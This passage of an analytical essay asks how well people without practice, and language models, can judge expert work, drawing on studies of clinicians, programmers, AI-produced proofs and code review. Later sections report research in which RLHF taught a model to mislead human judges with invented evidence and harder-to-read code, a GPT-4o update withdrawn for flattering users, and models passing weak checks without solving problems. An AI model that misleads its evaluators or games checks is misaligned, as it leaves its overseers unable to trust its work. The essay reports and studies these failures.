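Gymnastics judges come closer to rating quality, because they mark the performance itself. In one experiment, 58 judges marked videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam, and those who could do the skill marked more accurately than those who could not. Pizzera, Möller and Plessner later asked 35 judges to mark 21 gymnasts on the vault (*Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges*). This time, being able to do the skill made no difference to the marking, but judges with a higher licence did better than those with a lower one. The judges who could do the skill still looked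 at the gymnasts in much the same way as the highly licensed judges, with more attention to the feet.

The results may conflict because the apparatus differed, or because the vault experiment had fewer judges, which could have hidden a modest advantage. The effect of the licence suggests that training and experience in judging matter in their own right, as we would expect from Collins's doubts about whether reviewing is a practice. Neither result separates judges who had stopped practising from those who had never practised. If judges were grouped by whether they could do the skill at the time, a retired gymnast who no longer could would have been in the same group as someone who had never been on a beam.

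### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known study of skill loss from AI concerns doctors' ability to recognise growths in the colon. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish centres that began using AI late in 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

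The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The difference was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and for whether they had symptoms such as bleeding.

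A fall like that could lead to more deaths, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The records lacked a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment could not fully allow for this.

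The detection rate on days when the AI was on points the same way. It was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had managed without AI a few months before. Combined results from 20 randomised trials suggest that AI raises detection by about 8 points, which would put the rate at around 30 per cent even if the doctors' rate without AI had fallen by 6 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. A change in the patients would explain the low rate just as well.

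Even if the effect is real, it may not be a loss of skill in the usual sense. Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused without the AI, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while using AI. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully might recover quickly if reminded to do so, but one who can no longer tell an adenoma from a fold in the bowel would need retraining.

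van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, replied that doctors may reasonably shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as making sure that they have seen the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear, and they recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their answer to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

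A longer study found no such decline. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors at a single centre over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, with AI in half of the examination rooms. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI, while those who started with low rates did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. This study was not randomised either, and its doctors may have been improving for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill. In both studies the doctors still did many examinations without AI, so neither shows what happens to doctors who stop working without it altogether.

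### People who learn with AI from the start

Beginners who rely on AI may never become practitioners. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with access to AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical engineer with AI would have scored below about three-quarters of those without. Of the randomised experiments on this question, this one is the most relevant to judging, because someone would need to understand the library to check code that uses it.

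Screen recordings suggested that engineers who handed the work to AI learned less, while those who used AI but stayed engaged learned about as much as the engineers without it. But the engineers chose how to use AI, and the less interested ones may have been more likely to delegate.

Experiments in other subjects give mixed results:

- *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with 354 people who solved fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 available for the first 12 of 15 problems. When they had to work without it, they did worse than the group that had never had it, and they gave up more readily.
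- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked a simulated AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. How much reasoning they still did for themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked. Weaker solvers may simply have asked more.
- Contractor and Reyes, also described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, found the opposite with 211 people in supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain was still there a week later. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, and those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it.

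How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it, but this comparison is weaker than the randomised ones because people chose for themselves how to use it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews such experiments and cautions that they do not establish a lasting loss of skill. It also mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people benefited from AI help and showed no detectable loss afterwards.

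Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them qualified for two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds admitting people who practise with AI's help and excluding those who have AI do the practice problems for them. This evidence is observational, but it has a practical use. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI and differ greatly in skill, so an organisation that wants to know which of them could review code would have to test them without AI.

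### Lapsed practitioners against people who never practised

Lapsed practitioners can reasonably be expected to judge better than special interactional experts, because they have made the field's typical mistakes themselves, may remember its methods long after losing their speed, and could probably relearn the work faster than a newcomer could learn it. But they may also trust outdated knowledge, as Collins did in the 2015 game when he marked physicists down over the effect of wind. Someone who had once measured that effect might have been even slower to doubt the old knowledge.

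None of the studies described here tests which of these matters more. Aglioti and colleagues combined the coaches with the journalists, and the research on former players as basketball coaches measured how many games their teams won. The studies of older peer reviewers could not separate the effects of ageing from those of giving up research.

Software would be a good field for a proper test, because many managers stopped programming on a known date and some product managers have never programmed but have worked beside programmers for years. Researchers could recruit working programmers, lapsed programmers, people who had never programmed but knew the field well, and people new to it. Without AI, everyone would write a short program, explain what an unfamiliar program does, and accept or reject a set of designs, some sound and some with planted flaws. The three tasks would measure doing,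 recognising and rating separately. The researchers would also record how long each person had practised, how long ago they had stopped and how often they still talked to programmers.

Some of the planted flaws should be of kinds that were familiar before the lapsed programmers stopped programming, and others should come from newer tools. If the lapsed programmers caught the old kinds and missed the new ones, their knowledge would be out of date, and a briefing might be enough to update it. If they missed both, they would have lost some of their judgement. Each group would probably need more than a hundred people if scores varied as much as those of the BMJ's reviewers.

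Even a large comparison would have the problem that people do not stop practising at random. Companies may promote their best programmers into management, or the ones who like programming least may volunteer. A company about to hand its programming to AI could avoid this by choosing half of its programmers at random to keep writing code by hand one day a week, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend for doctors. It could test everyone's judgement at the start, after six months and then yearly. But each test gives people some practice, and Tatel warns that such relearning can hide the loss that a study is meant to measure. The company would therefore need to use new material each time and test some programmers only once, at the end.

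## Large language models as fluent experts without practice

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. After training, it can discuss laser physics or auditing without having built a laser or signed an audit opinion. It may therefore be the purest interactional expert, and a cleaner test than any person of what language alone can teach.

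Some of Collins's own arguments support describing language models as fluent experts without practice. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) argued that a machine would need no more than a minimal body to converse as people do. A language model has no body at all, yet it can discuss chairs and tennis. Language models therefore seem to support Collins in his dispute with Dreyfus over the role of the body.

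Collins nevertheless thinks that models get their knowledge in the wrong way. He takes a field's language to be the talk of people who know one another, whereas a model learns mainly from written text. Birhane and McGann (2024) object more broadly in *Large Models of What?*, arguing that the bolder claims about models assume that a language is complete and that data can capture all of it.

### From talk to text

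Collins and Thorne set out the case in a model of how scientific knowledge develops. A new idea starts with one person or a few, when little has been written about it. Specialists then argue over it in conversation, and by email once they know one another. As they come to agree, they write down more of what they know, first informally and then on preprint servers and in journals. They never write down all of it, and each new idea brings more unwritten knowledge, such as the TEA laser's need for a short lead.

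Collins and Thorne find it hard to see how computers could contribute to the science of Covid lockdowns, which stays open to dispute because it depends on what people will tolerate. At the other extreme, they see no reason why machines should not contribute to what they call hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology, whose researchers agree so fully on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles.

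A model has access only to what specialists have written down. Where specialists are still arguing, the text is sparse and inconsistent, and so are the model's answers. On questions they have settled, the model gives sound answers. When Collins and Thorne asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, every answer was no. On this account, many of models' apparent gains in cleverness come from people writing down more of what they have worked out. Models would then be at their worst on new research, where funders and managers most need a judge.

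But a model can learn from records of talk. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, drew on 700 conversations between maths tutors and young pupils. Each ended in a pupil's mistake, such as answering 99 when the tutor asked for 6 times 9 + 2, and came with the tutor's reply and the one an expert teacher would have given. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used some of these conversations to write out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. Cho and colleagues gave these steps to people who had never tutored maths, and gave other novices a three-step method that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing expert tutors. Both groups, each with about 90 people after exclusions, then replied to new mistakes. Those who used the model's steps came closer to the experts' standard than those who used the method drawn from interviews.

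In Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge, which the tutors could have put into words but hadn't. The task was elementary, and because GPT-4o also scored the replies, the novices' gain partly reflects its criteria for good tutoring. Still, the study suggests that models can recover some of what practitioners leave unsaid if somebody records them at work. Physicists, however, rarely publish transcripts of the conversations in which they decide whose results to trust.

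Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining an expert community and learning from its talk, as Collins did. Like him, the model would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole. They also think it would be dangerous to continually feed speech into models, because scientists control who takes part in their discussions, but nobody would control the recordings in the same way.

The two sides may also mean different things by tacit knowledge. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an argument by Budding that models can have it in a sense proposed by the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system knows a rule tacitly if one internal structure, whatever its origin, produces all the behaviour that the rule describes. For Collins, human intelligence is a property of societies, not of individuals, so a model could have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense and lack the collective kind.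 A manager choosing a judge can leave this question open and look at how the model performs.

### The goat and the car

Collins and Thorne tested their account with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to box B. The contestant should accept, because the car has a one-in-three chance of being in A and a two-in-three chance of being in B.

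In 2023 Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the boxes had glass doors. ChatGPT recommended switching, although the contestant could see inside the boxes. Later it gave the right answer. Collins and Thorne suppose that people had discussed the glass doors online, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand. But Collins then tried his own version, with ordinary doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. That version was presumably not on the internet, and Collins and Thorne admit that the success "remains a puzzle".

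In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a new version of the Monty Hall problem, in which a few survivors of an apocalypse play the game. A contestant who has chosen A sees a goat in C and must decide whether to switch. All 20 models recommended switching. Collins and Thorne also explained the original problem to people, asked them about the new version, and received 14 replies. They set aside two that gave no reasons and two that got stuck disputing the original solution. The other ten all considered that survivors might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car they may not be able to refuel. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which has two chances in three of holding one.

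The comparison favoured the people, who had just heard the standard solution and could guess that the apocalypse was there for a reason. The models received only the question, which referred to "the Monty Hall game" and left out what the contestant wanted. They also came from only about ten companies, and six were versions of ChatGPT, so the 20 attempts were not independent. Developers have since released much newer models. Collins and Thorne expected later models to do better because their puzzle had been published. A fair test of that explanation would need a new puzzle for each generation of models, kept off the internet until everyone had answered.

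Models can also fail because there is too much text on a subject, a problem Collins and Thorne call overshadowing. In one of two examples they take from Nikhil Anand, he told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope and asked for the chance that it would be alive a day later. It answered 50 per cent, as if this were Schrödinger's cat. He also asked how a farmer and a goat could cross a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one animal. The answer was a complicated series of crossings, apparently borrowed from an old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage.

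Overshadowing would be a serious fault in a judge, because flawed work often looks like sound work with one detail changed. Collins and Thorne acknowledge that it may also explain the answers about the apocalypse. If so, the models had the relevant knowledge, since people have written plenty about what disaster survivors would need. Asking the models afterwards whether a survivor would rather have a goat or a car would have helped to show whether they lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

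In June 2026 Collins and Thorne, with Robert Evans and Paul Newbury, published a classification of 13 kinds of failure in language models, all of which they trace to where models get their information. Three kinds are failures of reflexivity, four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) describes the one that matters most for judging, the "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not there is a reliable basis for an answer. People learn from an early age when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty, and the four call this a "classroom sensibility". A judge without it would give a verdict even on designs it had no means of assessing. The classification illustrates each kind of failure with an example, so it can serve as a list of things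 to look for, but it does not show how often current models, or human reviewers, fail in these ways.

### Passing for human

In 2008 Collins claimed that "no machine will pass a well-designed Turing Test" unless someone found a way to embed it in lived social life. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran such a test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge held simultaneous five-minute text conversations with a person and a program, then said which was the person. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They took Meta's LLaMa 3.1 for the human 56 per cent of the time with the same instructions.

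Whether this refutes Collins depends on what counts as a well-designed test. Five minutes of general conversation is a much easier test than a gravitational-wave physicist's questions, and a program that passes it has not shown expertise in anything. Collins could also say that training on what people write embeds a machine in social life. He and Thorne partly support this view when they write that neural networks come much closer to such embedding than earlier kinds of AI. This reply would save his prediction, but he would have to concede that a machine can learn from text much of what he thought it could learn only by living among people.

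An expert version of the test could repeat the 2015 game with a model in Collins's place. Some questions should cover points that specialists have settled in conversation but not yet published, because Collins and Thorne's account implies that the model would do badly on those and well on the rest. A model whose training data included recent papers might correctly answer the question about underground noise that caught Collins out.

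### Models that do the work

A model that passed every such test would still not count as a special interactional expert if it could do the work, as the best models now can in mathematics.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computing the determinant of a large table takes a manageable number of additions and multiplications, and Leslie Valiant conjectured that computing the permanent does not. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n table needs at least about

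exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations, where c is some positive constant. Any polynomial n^k can be written as exp(k · log n). Because (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of log n, the number of operations eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is a weaker bound but still settles the conjecture. Neither result covers number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant.

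Three days earlier Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds:

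- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proves that statement.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Only the first of these relies on anyone's grasp of number theory.

Collins and Thorne could reply that the intelligence still lay with people, and the Riemann proof gives this view some support. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge spent months on the work and that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.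 When Claude produced a partial result on the same subject in August, Anthropic described it as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

The reply is weaker for other results. Torres also reports that OpenAI released more than 370 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, and nobody calls them merely fluent. Collins and Thorne write that models fail on new kinds of questions that the written corpus does not discuss. Valiant's question was old, but nobody had written down the answer.

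One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied. Yet she described the proof's strange recursive construction as completely new.

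The model is the opposite of a special interactional expert, because it did the work but the paper reads as if its writer had never belonged to the field. Collins's view that every contributory expert is also an interactional expert therefore seems not to hold for machines, which can learn a craft without learning to explain it to its practitioners. Machines can still explain some of the work. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model about one step, it gave a usable summary assembled from claims scattered through the paper.

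The Riemann proof has the same difficulty, but more extreme. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three new AI-assisted proofs by how far people have digested them and puts this one last, though he notes that it at least has a human author to ask.

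OpenAI released a computer-checked Lean proof with its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Torres describes an argument by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that this proof does not match the written one. If they are right, the computer check is no evidence that the written proof is correct, however readable it is.

### Where the label still fits

Mathematics may be a special case. *faking versus making*, a newsletter essay, suggests that in mathematics and logic the axioms make it possible to get from what people have already written to important theorems that nobody has yet stated. Its author expects the difference between talking and contributing to matter more in fields where authorities disagree and later work overturns results.

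Models have also had a kind of practice in mathematics and programming. Developers have them attempt large numbers of problems and reinforce the attempts that pass a check. These models have learned from something like a student's exercises as well as from language, with a check of the outcome in place of the teacher. Models get much less of this practice in open-ended work, because nobody can tell soon enough which attempts were good.

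A machine can demonstrate skill without language when its results can be checked. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) quote a mathematician who compared the Navier–Stokes result to the computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could not discuss chess, but everyone could see that it had won.

Collins and Thorne would probably explain the proofs by calling mathematics close to hypernormal, since mathematicians agree on what a proof is. But they describe hypernormal science as limited by time and resources, with no need for creativity, which poorly describes a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. Being able to check the answer seems to be what matters, however much invention it takes to find it.

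On this view, the description of language models as fluent but lacking practical ability is least accurate in formal mathematics and most accurate where nobody can check the work until much later, as in choosing which line of research to pursue. It may be true of some tasks in a field and false of others. For example, a model might prove a conjecture but judge poorly which conjectures are worth proving.

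### Models as judges of expert work

A model that can do a task may not judge it well, so its judgement needs to be tested separately. This is usually done by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, had specialists and a model choose between pairs of AI-written answers. The model agreed with dietitians on the better answer 68 per cent of the time and with clinical psychologists 64 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

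Those figures look poor, but they mean little without knowing how often two dietitians agree with each other. The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues gives an idea of how low agreement between experts can be. To check GPT-4o's scoring, they had experienced tutors rate 40 replies to pupils, in two sets of 20, with six tutors rating each reply. The reliability of the six tutors' average, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for one set and 0.77 for the other. A standard formula converts the reliability R of an average of six ratings into that of a single tutor:

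single-tutor reliability = R / (6 − 5R)

This gives 0.42 for the first set and 0.36 for the second. The figures fall to about 0.2 for whether a reply sounded human. One tutor's ratings therefore predict another's poorly, and a model could disagree substantially with a particular tutor without being a worse judge than that tutor's colleagues. Comparing the model with the average of a panel, as Cho and colleagues did, is fairer.

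They also averaged GPT-4o's ratings over ten runs. As with distant peer reviewers, averaging does not remove errors that all the ratings share, so an organisation that replaced a panel with ten runs of one model might get the same blind spot in every run.

Like the imitation game, a test of agreement rewards a model for sharing the experts' mistakes, so testing whether a judge can find faults is more useful. In the small test described earlier, GPT-4 found about as many planted errors as human reviewers did, but that model dates from 2023.

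On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that was meant to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft. Roughly eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that readers using various AI models were reporting problems with the argument. A reported problem may be harmless or repairable. But anyone competent can check the step in question, so it does not matter whether the model that flagged it understood number theory as its practitioners do. When a model predicts that a research plan will fail, there is no such step to check.

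## How well people judge work produced by AI

Practitioners who judge one another's work rely on more than the work itself. The gravitational-wave physicists dismissed Clapham's paper partly because its style was wrong, and a manager who knows that an engineer rarely complains will listen when she does. People judging AI-produced work lose most of these clues. A person who wrote like a member of a field had usually spent years in it, but a language model can write that way about almost any field, whether or not its conclusion is right. Clumsy writing is also an unreliable sign of quality. Dana Moshkovitz found the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture nearly unreadable, but she called one of its constructions completely new.

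AI produces a great deal of work, and developers have trained models partly on people's approval, which can reward looking right as well as being right.

### More work to check

*数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), an article from the Chinese popular-science publisher 果壳, reports that physicists posted about 30 per cent more papers on high-energy theory in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Many of them now use AI to do calculations, reproduce papers and look for mistakes in old ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) called validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question facing policymakers and funders of science.

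Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said that it had shrunk. They also said they spent substantial time verifying AI output. Codreanu and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to experiments and validation.

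Suppose a researcher spends four days on an analysis and a fifth day checking it. If AI cuts the four days to half a day and checking still takes a full day, the researcher can finish about three analyses a week instead of one, but spends two-thirds of the time checking. Even if AI did the analysis instantly, the researcher could not finish more than five a week without checking less.

Scientists seem to check AI's work selectively. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which is a sensible use of limited time. OpenAI produced the study, which counts only follow-ups sent to ChatGPT and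 so leaves out any checking that scientists did by hand or in the laboratory.

### Training on approval

Developers have long used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make models more helpful. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict the ratings, then trains the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the raters miss certain mistakes, training doesn't reward the model for avoiding them and may reward it for hiding them.

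Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no attempt to make a model deceptive. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People judged the model's output from before and after RLHF without knowing which version they were seeing. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried training on two sets of ratings, one from people who had judged arguments about similar passages and one from the general public's preferences between chatbots.

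| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings specific to the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training made the model's answers hardly any more correct. With the task-specific ratings, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. Its code became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

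The programming result partly reflects the study's design. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. People checking programs had written about 2.4 simple tests on average, and this substitute predicted people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's. But rewarding a model only for passing two easy tests is likely to teach it to pass them and nothing more. The models were also small, and the people judging the answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, all working quickly. A specialist with more time would presumably do better, but a manager with thirty reports to read might not.

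The earlier worked example of error rates rests on the assumption that polish hurts the weaker judge most. Wen and colleagues did not test that assumption, because they did not compare strong judges with weak ones. They did show that training can produce this polish without anyone intending it.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, because the update flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but like Roger Boisjoly before the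 Challenger launch, they could not put what they had noticed into numbers, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

Developers now also train models on problems where a program can check the answer, as the last section described. This training doesn't reward a model for pleasing a person, but the model can still learn to pass a weak check without solving the problem.

### Researchers who graded AI's answers to their own questions

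In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had researchers grade, as conference reviewers, an AI agent's work on the central questions of their own unpublished papers. The two papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful chips and the open web.

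The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and debugging their own equipment. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. One agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found its methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

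The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have graded harshly. Two papers is also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but stronger models have come out since.

The agents' papers were also easy to reject. Both reviewers complained about the writing, which Africa called "dense and heavily hedged", even though Kirgis and colleagues had already asked the agents for a more readable version. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit. The experiment therefore shows that close practitioners can recognise bad AI research when it is badly presented, but not how they would judge a bad paper that was well written.

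Suppose an AI system tries to invent a better way of training models, achieves almost no improvement, and reports success. Anyone who measures the improvement will catch the overstatement, but a funder who has only the write-up will have to notice it by reading.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study mostly erred the other way. They began with attractive claims, withdrew them when the evidence went against them, and hedged the rest. Their papers were still bad, so a cautious tone does not show that the work is sound.

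The experts can be wrong too. The theoretical physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 problems that physicists had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them. To find out where it had gone wrong on the rest, Raju's team gave it the human solutions. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, according to 果壳. After the physicists rechecked, its score was 49 out of 50, so presumably at least four of the experts' answers had been wrong.

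Anyone who grades AI work against their own answer risks marking correct work wrong. Raju's team could correct its mistake because a calculation can be checked once somebody points to the suspect step. Researchers can't do the same with a theory of quantum gravity. 果壳 mentions a researcher who says they developed a new theory with Astra, and neither an experiment nor a computer can test it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan generalise from such contrasts, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same distinction about benchmarks, which have mostly measured tasks where success is easy to verify. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also co-authored Kirgis and colleagues' study,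 so these findings are not independent.

Noisy judging may explain some of the gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on research. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A model's progress from poor to middling research might hardly show in verdicts this noisy, whereas every improvement counts on a verifiable task. But noise doesn't explain the poor verdicts on the two papers in the study, which were not close calls.

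### Code that passes its tests

In software, people can compare an outcome check with a practitioner's verdict on the same work. The check is usually a set of automated tests, and the practitioners are a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go into the shared code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI. All but 31 of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

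METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so a refusal does not prove that a change is bad. METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have refused about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

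The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good work by AI as often as good work by people, which seems reasonable because they did not know who wrote each change. But the human changes had already been through rounds of comment and revision, while each model had only one attempt. METR thinks that better instructions and a chance to revise could remove many of the problems. The newest model it tested dates from 2025, and its evidence that the gap is widening is weak.

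Some of the refused changes did not fix the problem, or broke something else, and the tests had missed it. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. An experienced programmer from another project could find the first kind of fault with enough time. Knowing how a project's members like things done is closer to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, and people learn it by working on the project or spending a lot of time with those who do.

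Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write a test to confirm one specific change, so the test may reject a different solution that works equally well. This was rare in METR's sample, where only 1 of 27 problems had a fix that failed the tests but that the maintainers would have accepted.

A non-programmer who manages programmers could use the tests without understanding the code, provided that someone competent had written them. This is becoming less safe to assume. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI research, reports that the vast majority of people its author meets at leading AI laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems, and that they increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code as well. If the same model misunderstands the problem both when it writes the program and when it writes the tests,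 the program will pass, and the manager won't be able to tell from the results that it is wrong.

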